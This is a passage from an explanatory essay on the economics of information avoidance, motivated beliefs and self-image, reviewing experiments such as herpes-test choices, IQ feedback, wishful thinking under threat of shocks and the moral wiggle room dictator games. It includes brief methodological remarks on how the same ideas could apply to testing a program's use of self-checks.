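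Researchers can more directly rule out cost as the reason people avoid information by paying them to learn it. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by the economist Rebecca Thornton, in which 20% of people did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to. But collecting a result still takes time, and other people may notice the visit.

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, tried to remove these reasons as well. They gave 194 students information about two herpes viruses: type 1, which usually causes cold sores, and type 2, which usually causes genital herpes. Neither has a cure, but drugs can shorten outbreaks and make carriers less likely to infect a partner. For each virus, students chose between taking a test and receiving $11, or skipping it and receiving $1. Another pair of questions reversed the amounts to find out who would give up $10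 to take the test.

About one in ten students would then give blood and receive what they had chosen in one of the questions. These students had to give blood even if they had refused the test, so a fear of needles was no reason to refuse. An independent laboratory would send the results confidentially, and anyone who tested positive could get free counselling.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
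| Gave up $10 to avoid the test (students who did this task first) | 5% | 16% |
| Gave up $10 to avoid the test (all students) | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Gave up $10 to take the test (all students) | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Students' average estimate of their own chance of infection | 34% | 10% |

In the best-known result, three times as many students avoided the type 2 test as the type 1 test, but that comparison uses only the half of the sample who had not yet done a separate lottery task. Among all the students, the ratio is less than two to one, and more than twice as many gave up money to take the type 2 test as gave up money to avoid it.

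The difference between the viruses still suggests that dread matters. More students avoided the type 2 test even though they thought they were much less likely to have that virus, so a higher expected chance of bad news cannot explain the difference. Of 21 clear avoiders who had to choose between the two tests, 13 gave up $10 to take the type 1 test instead of the type 2, and 3 did the reverse. But students also thought type 2 carried more stigma, so they may have feared other people's reactions as well as the illness.

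The students' explanations are mixed. Of 25 avoiders who answered a later survey, 15 said they would like to know whether they had herpes. They may have misunderstood the earlier choice, given the answer that sounded responsible, or wanted to find out somewhere else. Of the ten who said they would rather not know, nine cited stress or anxiety, but five also worried that other people would find out, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. So only about 5% of the students both gave up money to avoid a test and said they did not want to know.

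Ganguly suggested in NPR's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss, Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014) that frightening people about a disease may put them off testing. Another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments gives this idea little support. They asked 236 people when they would take a test for each of two versions of a fictional, incurable disease. People rated their fear of one version at 6.1 out of 7 and of the other at 4.4, but about 15% avoided the test for the more frightening version and 16% for the milder one. Some individuals did put off the test for longer when the disease was worse. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the herpes choices, but they suggest that fear affects people differently.

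### Feedback on intelligence and looks

An IQ score can hurt simply because of what it implies about the person, whereas a herpes result concerns their future health. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011), participants either took an IQ test or had their looks rated by other participants. Each person then privately received a hint about their final result and could choose whether to learn the full result. People who had done worse than they expected were less likely to want it, and some would pay to avoid it.

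Some people would pay to avoid the information, so its cost cannot explain why they avoid it. Eil and Rao also ran a neutral version in which the feedback did not concern a quality that people care about. In that version, whether the early news was good or bad did not affect whether people wanted more. This makes it unlikely that people lose interest after an unfavourable signal. Self-esteem is the most natural explanation for the avoidance, since the feedback was not about an illness or other later event.

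Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, found a subtler form of avoidance, in which people accept feedback but choose a less informative kind. Participants chose what kind of feedback to receive about either their IQ rank or a random number. They were paid for accurate beliefs, so better information could earn them more money, yet they were less likely to choose the most informative feedback when it concerned their IQ. Many preferred feedback that made bad news stand out less, which fits the idea that people mind bad news more when it holds their attention.

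Eil and Rao also reported that people responded less consistently to bad news about themselves than to good news, but that finding is less secure. The economist Alexander Coutts found no difference between how people revised their beliefs in settings with good or bad news and in neutral ones. Batmanov and Grigoryeva, in a paper for the Institute for Replication, describe the evidence on optimistic updating as mixed. These disagreements are about how people respond to news they already have, so they do not overturn the finding that people ask for less news after a disappointment.

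A distorted starting belief could instead explain many kinds of avoidance, because someone who wrongly thinks she is safe will see little use in a test. But researchers can easily mistake accurate beliefs for optimism. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease and everyone knows their own fate. The other 95 will correctly say their risk is below average, and the group will look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for statistical problems of this kind and found no remaining optimism. An avoidance study therefore needs to compare each person's belief with their actual risk, as Oster and colleagues tried to do.

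### Investors in a falling market

The best-known example outside the laboratory is the ostrich effect, in which investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down. Golman and colleagues describe two studies that found this effect, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) and Sicherman and colleagues (2016).

An investor who doesn't log in to her account after the market falls may dread seeing the losses. She may also know from the news roughly what she would find, and not think the details worth her time. Or she may avoid looking as a form of self-control, because she worries that she would panic and sell. Login records can't be used to distinguish these motives, because nobody offered the investors money to look.

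Weekend behaviour is more revealing because prices cannot change while the market is closed. Investors were more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market had risen. They had nothing new to learn after the first visit, so they seem to have enjoyed looking at their gains. This supports the idea that people get pleasure from paying attention to good news, but it is only indirect evidence that they avoid bad news. For example, someone who doesn't want to see the balance of a bank account she already knows is empty is avoiding a thought more than information.

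### Wanting to know sooner

Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, found that most participants preferred to learn a result sooner when they were sure to learn it eventually. Waiting became more attractive when participants could keep their attention off the event, especially if it was unpleasant. They also disliked getting news in pieces, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model of loss-averse people predicts. Changing the initial probabilities did not seem to affect participants' choices.

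That last result seems to conflict with Eil and Rao's finding that bad early feedback, which lowers a person's expectations, made people less willing to learn more. Both results can be right if expectations matter more when the news is about oneself.

In their lottery task, Ganguly and Tasoff found strong preferences both for learning the result immediately and for waiting. Each student had one envelope with a 10% chance of containing $10 and another with a 10% chance of containing $100. They could open an envelope immediately or wait until the end of the session, 20 to 40 minutes later. For the $100 envelope, 43% gave up 50 cents to open it immediately and 25% gave up 50 cents to wait. For the $10 envelope, the figures were 18% and 36%. Those who waited were delaying the information rather than avoiding it, since they knew they would see it within the hour. They may have wanted to enjoy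 the suspense.

These preferences were much weaker when Ganguly and Tasoff repeated the experiment with 99 people, using visible banknotes and dice so that nobody would suspect the draw was rigged. Only 34% gave up any money to change when they learned the result, compared with 83% before, even though giving up as little as five cents now counted. For the $100 prize, 13% paid to know sooner and 17% paid to wait. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that people were more frugal because an experimenter was nearby. If so, the number of people who will pay to get or avoid useless information depends heavily on the setting.

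Falk and Zimmermann's result about attention may help explain why most people in a laboratory want news early while more than 90% of people at risk of Huntington disease don't take the test. Someone waiting half an hour for a lottery result has little else to think about, whereas someone who might become ill in twenty years can go days without thinking about the disease. Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a Huntington result is also far more serious than a lottery result and cannot be undone.

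### When "avoidance" is the right word

The same standard can apply to any decision maker, including a machine. A program that could check its own work but doesn't may not have learned that the check is available, or it may need the time for something else. A researcher could first test whether the program runs the same check, taking the same amount of time, when nothing about its own performance is at stake. If it skips the check just as often then, there is no reason to call its behaviour avoidance.

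If a program skips a check more often when its own performance is at stake, the researcher still has to ensure that running the check carries no penalty or, better, earns a reward. The researcher must also repeat the choice, since a program that chose at random would refuse half the time. Even some of the students in Ganguly and Tasoff's study paid both to get one herpes result and to avoid the other. To claim that the program refuses useful information, the researcher must also use a check that could improve a later decision.

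A consistent refusal could still have an ordinary explanation that Good's theorem leaves out. Someone else might react to the result, or knowing it might make the program perform worse. The researcher can rule out the first by keeping the result private, and can test for the second by giving the program the result without a choice and measuring its later performance. If the refusals continue after these checks, it is fair to call them avoidance, whether by a person or a program. Finding the motive takes another experiment, such as one that varies how bad the news could be while keeping its cost and usefulness the same.

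## Beliefs held because they are pleasant

Someone who declines evidence by refusing a test can still hold an accurate belief. If a patient has a 40% chance of having a condition and never gets tested, she is right to keep believing 40%. Another patient might take the test and get a positive result that should raise her estimate to 67%, but distort her belief by settling on 50% because it frightens her less.

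A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful, beyond what the evidence supports. Avoiding a test and discounting its results have different effects on average beliefs. Of 100 patients like these, 40 are ill. If they all avoid the test, their average estimate of their chance of being ill is 40%. If they all take it, accept negative results and raise their estimate only to 50% after positive ones, the average is about 32%, which breaks the average-belief rule.

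Molnar and Loewenstein point out that changing reality often takes effort, but changing a belief is in principle trivially easy. A theory of motivated beliefs therefore has to explain why people don't believe whatever they like. George Akerlof and William Dickens gave one answer in 1982. In their model, workers in a dangerous industry play down the risk of an accident to feel less afraid, but they may then go without safety equipment.

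### Balancing optimism against bad decisions

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, built a general theory on this trade-off. In its simplest form, an investor chooses a portfolio, looks forward to the payoff and then receives it. Leaving out discounting, her wellbeing is

½ × (expected utility according to her beliefs) + ½ × (expected utility according to the true probabilities).

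The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, and the second is what she will get on average. She invests according to her beliefs, so rosier beliefs raise the first term but can lower the second. Her optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize the total. They can exaggerate the chance of a possible event, but they cannot include an impossible one, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

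A little optimism makes a person better off than an accurate belief would. Making the belief slightly rosier adds pleasure in proportion to the change. It also moves her decision slightly away from the best one, but the payoff is nearly flat around the best decision, like the ground at the top of a hill, so she loses very little. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order loss.

Suppose the true chance of success is p and the person believes it is b. Her pleasure is w × b, and acting on a wrong belief costs k × (b − p)². Raising b a little adds pleasure at the rate w and cost at the rate 2k(b − p). The two rates are equal when

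b = p + w/(2k).

With w = 0.1 and k = 1, the best belief is 0.05 above the truth.

| Bias (b − p) | Extra pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Doubling k halves the bias, so people should be most realistic where mistakes do the most harm. If mistakes do no harm, the best belief is that success is certain. The same algebra would apply to an AI system whose reward combined a bonus for confidence with a squared penalty for error.

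In Brunnermeier and Parker's full model, investors overestimate the return on whatever they have bet on, and they like long shots. Even identical investors can come to disagree. In one example, a share pays 1.2 with a probability of 75% and 0.4 with a probability of 25%, and a safe bond pays 1. Investors with accurate beliefs would value the share at 1 and not hold any. With optimal expectations, the price settles at 0.986. At that price, an investor does equally well by being optimistic about the share and buying it or by being pessimistic about it and betting against it. Some investors do each, and both groups overestimate the return on their own bets.

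People are sometimes too pessimistic, but the simple formula always produces optimism. Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, cites an experiment in which students' forecasts of their exam marks turned from optimistic to pessimistic as the day of the results approached. Chen's explanation is that high hopes make failure more painful. To add this to the formula, suppose failure brings disappointment of d × b. The probability of failure is 1 − p, so w becomes w − d(1 − p). If d is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, someone with an 80% chance of success should believe it is 83%, and someone with a 20% chance should believe it is 17%.

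### Self-confidence and selective memory

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, optimism only makes decisions worse. But confidence can also help people do things they would otherwise put off, as Bénabou and Tirole argued in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* in 2002.

Suppose a project takes effort worth 30 and success would later bring a benefit worth 100. Well in advance, a woman wants to attempt it if her chance of success is above 30%. When the day comes, she gives future benefits only half the weight of present effort, so she will start only if she thinks her chance is above 60%. If she has learned that it is 50%, she will drop a project she had earlier wanted to attempt. Her earlier self therefore has a reason to keep bad news from her later self.

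The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre objected that people who deceive themselves would have to know and not know the same thing at once. Bénabou and Tirole answer that a person may know bad news today but not remember it later. People can influence what they remember by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of failure or finding reasons to dismiss a critic. They must also forget why they did these things. For example, someone may remember drinking a lot of wine one evening but not whether she drank it to forget.

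Her later self isn't naive, however. Charles Darwin made a point of immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Someone who knows this about herself will not take a lack of bad memories at face value. Let q be the chance that she received no bad news, and λ the chance that she remembers bad news if she did receive it. If she remembers none, the probability that there really was none is

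r = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)].

Suppose her chance of success is 90% if there was no bad news and 50% if there was. If bad news arrives half the time and she always forgets it, r is one half and she estimates her chance at 70%. She attempts the project every time, even though she knows that she forgets. But if bad news arrives 80% of the time, her estimate falls to 58%. She then never attempts the project, even when her chance is really 90%, because she can't tell whether there was no bad news or she forgot it.

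People can get stuck in a habit of forgetting bad news. Someone who usually forgets it puts little trust in her memory of a clean record, so forgetting one more failure is unlikely to make her dangerously overconfident. The risk is greater for someone who usually remembers bad news, because she does trust that memory. Bénabou and Tirole show that otherwise identical people can therefore end up either honest with themselves or in denial, and that denial can leave them worse off.

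Selective memory can also make most people overrate themselves without any error in reasoning. Suppose 70% of people receive bad news and four in five of them forget it. With the same chances of success as before, the 56% who forget overestimate their chance by 14 percentage points, while the 30% who never had bad news underestimate theirs by 26. The average error is zero, as Bayes' rule requires, although 86% of people think they are better than average. To show that optimism comes from bad reasoning, a researcher would have to find a group whose beliefs are too optimistic on average.

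### Staying close to the evidence

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, propose a more direct limit, in which a belief becomes more costly to hold the further it is from the evidence. For each possible outcome, let g be the probability that an objective observer would give it, h the probability that the person chooses to believe, and u its utility. The person chooses h to maximise

sum of h × u − (1/θ) × sum of h × ln(h/g).

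The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen beliefs are from the objective ones. A higher θ reduces the penalty for distorting beliefs.

With one good and one bad outcome, the solution multiplies the objective odds of the good outcome by e raised to the power θ × (difference in utility). If this multiplier is 1.5, an even chance becomes 60%, but a 1% chance becomes only about 1.5% and a 99% chance about 99.3%. An impossible event remains impossible. Multiplying the odds is more plausible than adding a fixed bias of 0.05, which would turn a 1% chance into 6%. Wishful thinking should therefore be strongest when the outcome is uncertain and the difference in utility is large.

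In a second version of the model, people choose how to interpret each new piece of evidence and then apply Bayes' rule to their interpretation. They tend to interpret evidence as supporting what they already think, so two people with opposing views can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, even though each reasons correctly from their own interpretation.

Caplin and Leahy cite a 1990 paper by Ito, based on a survey of Japanese firms about exchange rates, as evidence of wishful thinking. Exporters, who benefit from a weak yen, tended to expect a weaker yen than importers did. But exporters and importers may also follow different news. An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling which outcome people want.

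### Experiments with shocks and losses

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people to test whether anxiety about a bad outcome makes people less willing to believe it will happen. In the first, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and were asked whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers could earn money, so participants had no practical reason to favour the safe answer. Even so, they correctly identified only 68.6% of the patterns that threatened a shock, compared with 72.3% of the safe ones.

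The other experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks. In this table, wishful thinking is accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One tilted pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2. One tilted pattern | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3. Eight patterns in a row | 426 | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
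| 4. Red and blue dots | 407 | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5. One tilted pattern, described as losses | 300 | Losing £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5. One tilted pattern, described as gains | 300 | Not gaining £0.50 | About −5 |

The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. This fits Caplin and Leahy's idea that evidence limits wishful thinking.

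Engelmann and colleagues also checked two other explanations. The first was that fear simply made people perform badly. If so, they should have done better when no loss was possible than they did on average when losses were possible. Accuracy without possible losses was 2.7 points higher in the second experiment and almost identical in the fourth, too small a difference to explain the effect. The second explanation was that some participants thought their answers could prevent a loss. But the 81% who correctly said afterwards what caused the losses showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest.

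Forgetting combined with perfect Bayesian reasoning cannot fully explain the results either. In the shock experiment, half the patterns were threatening, but participants put the chance that a pattern was threatening at 48.6% on average. The gap is small but statistically significant, and under the average-belief rule it should be zero. People also answered moments after seeing each pattern, which left little time for the selective memory that Bénabou and Tirole describe.

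The results give less support to the idea that people weigh pleasure against cost. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model whose solution has the same form as p + w/(2k), where the accuracy bonus is part of k, so a larger bonus should reduce the bias. In the first three experiments, making the bonus 20 to 200 times as large had no clear effect on the bias, though people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. Increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but raised wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. That result also counts against Caplin and Leahy's prediction that higher stakes increase wishful thinking.

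In the fourth experiment, participants could count the dots, and a larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking among those who said they sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception takes no effort up to a limit set by how unclear the evidence is, and is impossible beyond that. On this account, incentives reduce wishful thinking only if they lead people to get better evidence.

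The reversal in the fifth experiment may explain why earlier studies, which mostly used gains, found so little wishful thinking. People might insure themselves by saying they did not see a winning pattern, because if they are right they still have a chance of the accuracy bonus. The reversal was small and not statistically significant among participants who described themselves as risk-seeking, which fits the insurance explanation. The case for wishful thinking is therefore much stronger for bad prospects than for good ones.

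### Who chooses the belief?

Setting the best bias requires knowing the true probability, but a person who knew it would have trouble believing anything else. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is hard-wired and subconscious, so people do not know that their beliefs may be biased. They also suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when more is at stake. The bonus results fit this second suggestion poorly, because participants thought harder but in most of the experiments remained just as biased.

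Caplin and Leahy object that this splits the person into two selves, one that uses the true probabilities to choose beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to choose actions. If beliefs can change over time, the person has to keep switching between the two. The split makes more sense if parents choose beliefs for their children, since parent and child are separate people.

In Caplin and Leahy's own model, the true probabilities affect only how hard it is to distort a belief. Someone can know what the experts think and disagree, on the grounds that experts are often wrong. But this person cares only about how the future looks now, not about the harm a mistaken belief may do later. The model removes the divided self by dropping the concern for consequences that limited optimism in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory.

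### Two criticisms from Spiegler

Chen summarises two further problems that Ran Spiegler raised in 2008 with Brunnermeier and Parker's model. One is that adding an option nobody takes can change which of the other options a person chooses.

Suppose a bet wins 1 with a true probability of 10% and otherwise loses 1. Someone certain of winning gets an anticipatory pleasure of 1 and loses 0.8 on average, for a total of 0.2, so they are better off deluded and betting than refusing the bet. Now suppose there is also a second bet that wins 10 or loses 13 at the same odds. Someone certain of winning would take this larger bet, for a pleasure of 10 and an average loss of 10.7, a total of −0.7. To prefer the smaller bet, they would have to put the chance of winning at 57% or less, and their pleasure would then be at most 0.14, too little to offset the average loss of 0.8. They are now best off with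 beliefs realistic enough to make them refuse both bets. This caution might be sensible, but it means that their choices do not reveal a fixed ranking of the options.

Spiegler also objects that the theory cannot explain why people avoid information. Suppose a test can make a diagnosis more or less likely but cannot settle it. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the patient is free to treat the result as meaningless, keep her old belief and act as before. The test therefore cannot make her worse off, so she has no reason to avoid it.

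This argument does not apply to a conclusive test, because people in the model cannot believe something that the result has ruled out. That exception matters for Huntington disease, where the genetic test would end a carrier's hope. But the theory still does not easily explain why people avoid weaker evidence, as when an investor won't look at one bad month's results.

### Can behaviour reveal such beliefs?

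Someone who buys a risky share may expect it to do well or may simply enjoy the risk. Economists usually separate beliefs from tastes by assuming that neither affects the other, but a motivated belief depends on what the person likes. Watching which tests people choose does not solve the problem. Eliaz and Spiegler showed that these choices leave much of what a Bayesian reasoner feels about particular beliefs hidden, because her beliefs after a test must equal, on average, her belief before it.

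Salonia starts from the fact that people who distort evidence break that rule. They may also foresee doing so, and their efforts to prevent it can reveal both their beliefs and their tastes. Salonia therefore studies choices between contingent menus, which fix the actions that will be available later, depending on facts that are still unknown. For example, an investor can see her balance and move money if she opens her banking app, but can do neither if she leaves it closed. The actions that become available can themselves be informative.

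The first of Salonia's two main axioms weakens a standard rule of expected utility, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of the two a person prefers. Salonia requires this only for menus that lead to the same conclusions about the unknown facts, so people can still care about what they learn. Under the second axiom, a person feels no temptation if the action that is best according to the evidence is also best according to the belief she would most like to hold, so any temptation must come from distorted beliefs.

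Together with more standard conditions, these axioms describe someone who compromises between two expected utilities, one based on the Bayesian belief and the other on the distorted belief. From enough of her choices between contingent menus, an economist can work out her original beliefs, her tastes, her distorted beliefs and the weight she gives to the distortion. The economist can also find that the theory is wrong about her, if her choices violate the axioms.

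Salonia sketches an experiment in which someone has 10 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who will receive only an unknown share of the gift. Donors like to believe that most of the gift will arrive, but that belief makes them give more. With the utility function in the example, a donor who expects half the gift to arrive gives 8 units, and one who expects all of it to arrive gives 9. Before learning about the share, the donor can ask for a signal about it and commit to a gift for each possible signal. Someone who wants both the information and the commitment expects to misread the signal and give too much.

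The method depends on people foreseeing their own distortions. Salonia cites evidence that most people whose preferences change over time are at least partly aware of it. But the investors in Brunnermeier and Parker's model do not know that their beliefs may be biased, so they would see no reason to commit themselves in advance. For people like them, a researcher would need to compare their beliefs with the true probabilities, which Engelmann and colleagues knew because they had chosen the patterns themselves.

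## Psychological games and self-image

Most of the beliefs discussed so far have been about facts that the person could not change, such as whether she carried a gene or which way a pattern tilted. A taxi driver's belief about his tip is different because it concerns what his passenger is about to do, and the passenger may care what he believes.

Game theorists start from the game form, which specifies who the players are, what each can do and when, and what money or other material payoff each ends up with. In an ordinary game, they then give each player a utility for every way the game could end. Players use beliefs only to predict each other, so a player who moves last and has seen every earlier move can choose without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

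In a psychological game, a player's final utility depends on beliefs, the player's own or other people's, as well as on what happens in the game. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced the idea in 1989, but allowed only players' initial beliefs to affect utility. In 2009 Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it to beliefs that players revise during the game, other people's beliefs and players' own plans.

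### The tip

The utility of the traveller in the first section is the money she keeps minus θ times the amount by which her tip falls short of what the driver expects. She tips exactly what he expects if θ is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1. Say she has $20 and the driver expects $6. With θ at 1.5, tipping $6 gives her a utility of 14, tipping $7 gives 13 and tipping nothing gives 11. With θ at 0.5, tipping nothing gives 17 and is her best choice.

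She makes the last move, so in an ordinary game her best tip would be the same whatever the driver thought. Here it depends on what he expects, which she can only guess. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect $2 or $10. Each dollar above the first two has only a 50% chance of reducing her guilt, so it is worth paying only if θ is above 2. If θ is 1.5 she tips $2, and if θ is 3 she tips $10. When θ is 3, she would gain by finding out what he expects, because there is a 50% chance she could save $8 without feeling guilty.

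If a traveller avoids guilt by tipping exactly what the driver expects, guilt explains her tip even though she never feels it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that psychologists mostly study guilt that people feel, whereas economists also need to account for guilt that people avoid. They also doubt that the formula holds for every expectation. If the driver expected everything in her wallet, she might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

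### Where the expectation comes from

A patient's chance of carrying a gene is fixed before she makes any decision, but the driver's expectation is a forecast of the traveller's choice, and her choice depends on what she thinks he expects. If θ is above 1 and she knows what he expects, tipping nothing is stable when he expects nothing, and tipping $10 is stable when he expects $10. Solving the game means finding beliefs and actions that are consistent with each other. This game has many such combinations, and local custom may determine which one occurs.

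In other games, reasoning about the players narrows down what they could believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a trust game in which the first player can either keep $5 or let the second player decide. The second player can share, which gives each of them $10, or grab $14 and leave the first with nothing. Grabbing is worth 14 − θ × (what the first player expected to get) to the second player, where θ measures how prone to guilt he is. If the first player expected nothing, the second would grab however large θ was. But nobody would give up a sure $5 while expecting to get less than $5. The second player can work this out, so grabbing is worth at most 14 − 5θ to him, which is less than the $10 from sharing if θ is above 0.8. In that case, a first player who follows the same reasoning can safely trust him, because trusting him reveals the expectation that would make him feel guilty about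 grabbing. A promise to share can have a similar effect if the first player believes it and the second player knows that.

Sometimes no firm expectation is stable. People who care about reciprocity want to repay kindness, and they judge kindness by intentions. Suppose one player can either leave another with $5 or let her divide $10, either keeping $9 or giving him $9. If he expects her to keep the $9, letting her choose is kind, and she wants to repay him by giving it to him. If he expects her to give it to him, he seems to want the $9 for himself, and she wants to keep it. When her taste for reciprocity is strong enough, she does the opposite of whatever he firmly expects. High expectations therefore make a reciprocal player less generous, whereas they make a guilt-prone player more generous.

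### Preferences that depend on one's own plans

People also have expectations about themselves. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, treat a player's plan as a belief about what she will do, and that belief may be wrong. If her utility depends on what she expected, and her expectations depend on her plan, then her plan can change which action is best.

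Suppose a woman can take $7 for certain or bet on an even chance of $20, and each dollar by which she falls short of her expectation disappoints her as much as losing another dollar would. She expects $7 if she plans to take the certain payment and $10 if she plans to bet.

| Her plan | Utility of taking the $7 | Average utility of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Bet | 4 | 5 |

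She does best by carrying out whichever plan she has. If her preferences didn't depend on her expectations, two different plans could both be best only if they were equally good. Here the safe plan gives her 7 and the bet gives her 5, but once she expects to bet, the sure $7 feels like a loss of $3.

With slightly different feelings, she may have no firm plan that she would carry out. Suppose the sure amount is $5, the first $5 of any shortfall from what she expected doesn't bother her, and each further dollar bothers her as much as having $4 less. If she plans to take the $5, losing the bet would leave her only $5 short, which wouldn't bother her, so she would rather bet and get $10 on average. If she plans to bet, she expects $10, and losing would leave her $10 short, $5 of which would bother her. The bet is then worth 10 − ½ × 20 = 0, so she would rather take the $5.

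### What people learn after the last move

In 1994 the economist Douglas Bernheim published a model of conformity that Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate with clothes. People's tastes are spread evenly from 0 (the dullest colours) to 2 (the brightest), and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person loses utility equal to the square of the gap between the colour they like and the colour they wear, plus the square of the gap between 1 and the taste onlookers attribute to them.

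Suppose everyone wears colour 1, and onlookers would assume that anyone in another colour had an extreme taste of 0 or 2. Someone whose own taste is 0.5 loses 0.25 by wearing 1. They lose no status, because onlookers learn nothing from a colour that everyone wears and so assume this person's taste is the average, which is 1. Wearing 0.5 would avoid the loss of 0.25 but lower their status by 1. By the same comparison, nobody else has a reason to switch. This outcome depends on onlookers judging other colours harshly, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether they should, because nobody ever wears another colour.

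Now suppose everyone's true taste becomes public after they dress. The same person loses 0.25 in status whatever they wear, and wearing 1 would add 0.25 in discomfort, so everyone now wears the colour they like.

The two versions have the same choices and material payoffs, and the onlookers never act. The versions differ only in what the onlookers learn after the last choice. In an ordinary game this could not affect anyone's behaviour, and game theorists usually don't specify it. They have to specify it in a psychological game, and would also have to for an AI system whose reward depended on what an evaluator believed about its work.

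### Staying ignorant of harm to others

The onlooker can also be the person who acts. People don't always know or remember their own motives, so they may judge what kind of person they are from what they have done. Economists call it self-signalling when people act with this judgement in mind.

The best-known evidence comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides what both people get. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When dictators knew both people's payoffs, 74% chose B, the fair option.

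Other dictators knew only their own payoffs. A coin flip had decided whether the recipient's payoffs were the ones above or were swapped between the two options, which would make option A better for both people. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators in this version chose the fair option. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Researchers have since given versions of this game to language models.

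The result is odd if the dictator cares about what recipients get, since she should then want to know which option helps them. Unlike people who refuse medical tests or portfolio updates, she was not avoiding bad news about her own future.

### How chosen ignorance can be an excuse

If a dictator knows that she chose not to look, ignorance seems a poor excuse. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, show how it can still work on someone who reasons perfectly about herself. In their model, one part of the person knows how altruistic she is and acts, while another part sees only her actions and what she knew at the time. Her utility is

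(altruism × benefit to others − cost of helping, if she helps) − cost of looking + m × inferred altruism,

where m measures how much she cares about her self-image.

In a simplified case, looking is free, and helping costs 1 and has an 80% chance of bringing someone a benefit of 1.25 and a 20% chance of doing nothing. People's altruism is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and m is 0.8. Suppose everyone below 0.4 stays ignorant and does not help, while everyone above 0.4 looks and helps if it would do any good. Someone who stayed ignorant can then infer that her altruism is about 0.2, the average for her group, and someone who looked can infer 0.7. Anyone who refused to help while knowing that it mattered would infer 0. The possibilities for a woman whose altruism is really 0.38 are as follows.

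| What she does | Altruism she infers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stays ignorant and does not help | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Looks and finds that helping would do nothing | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Looks, finds that helping matters, and helps | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| Looks, finds that helping matters, and refuses | 0 | 0 |

If she looked and found that helping mattered, she would help. But looking is worth only 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.035 = 0.14 on average, less than the 0.16 she gets from ignorance, so she stays ignorant. She can then truthfully tell herself that she would have helped if she had known. Ignorance lowers her self-image, but less than knowingly refusing to help would, because somewhat altruistic people stay ignorant too.

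In this example, the 40% who infer 0.2 and the 60% who infer 0.7 have an average estimate of 0.5, which is the true average. Self-image can therefore explain the behaviour without the distorted beliefs of the previous section. Grossman and van der Weele prove that an equilibrium like this exists if helping is likely enough to matter and the cost or reward for looking is small enough.

They also ran two experiments to distinguish this explanation from a simple concern about who gets what. In one, some dictators could look before choosing, while others could look only after committing to a choice for each possible case. Information is more useful before a choice, so people who care only about outcomes should look more often then. Dictators were instead more likely to look once their choice was fixed. The other experiment varied the price of information and found that some dictators would pay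 to stay ignorant. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), argues that concern for other people's opinions cannot explain the results either.

### Laziness and inattention

A dictator might not click because clicking takes a little effort and delays the end of the experiment, or because some people go along with the default. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by making every dictator open one of two paper folders, either the one that revealed the recipient's payoffs or the one that hid them. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

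| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair option when they knew the payoffs | 74% | 78% |
| Stayed ignorant when they could | 44% | 53% |
| Chose the fair option when they could stay ignorant and interests conflicted | 37% | 22% |

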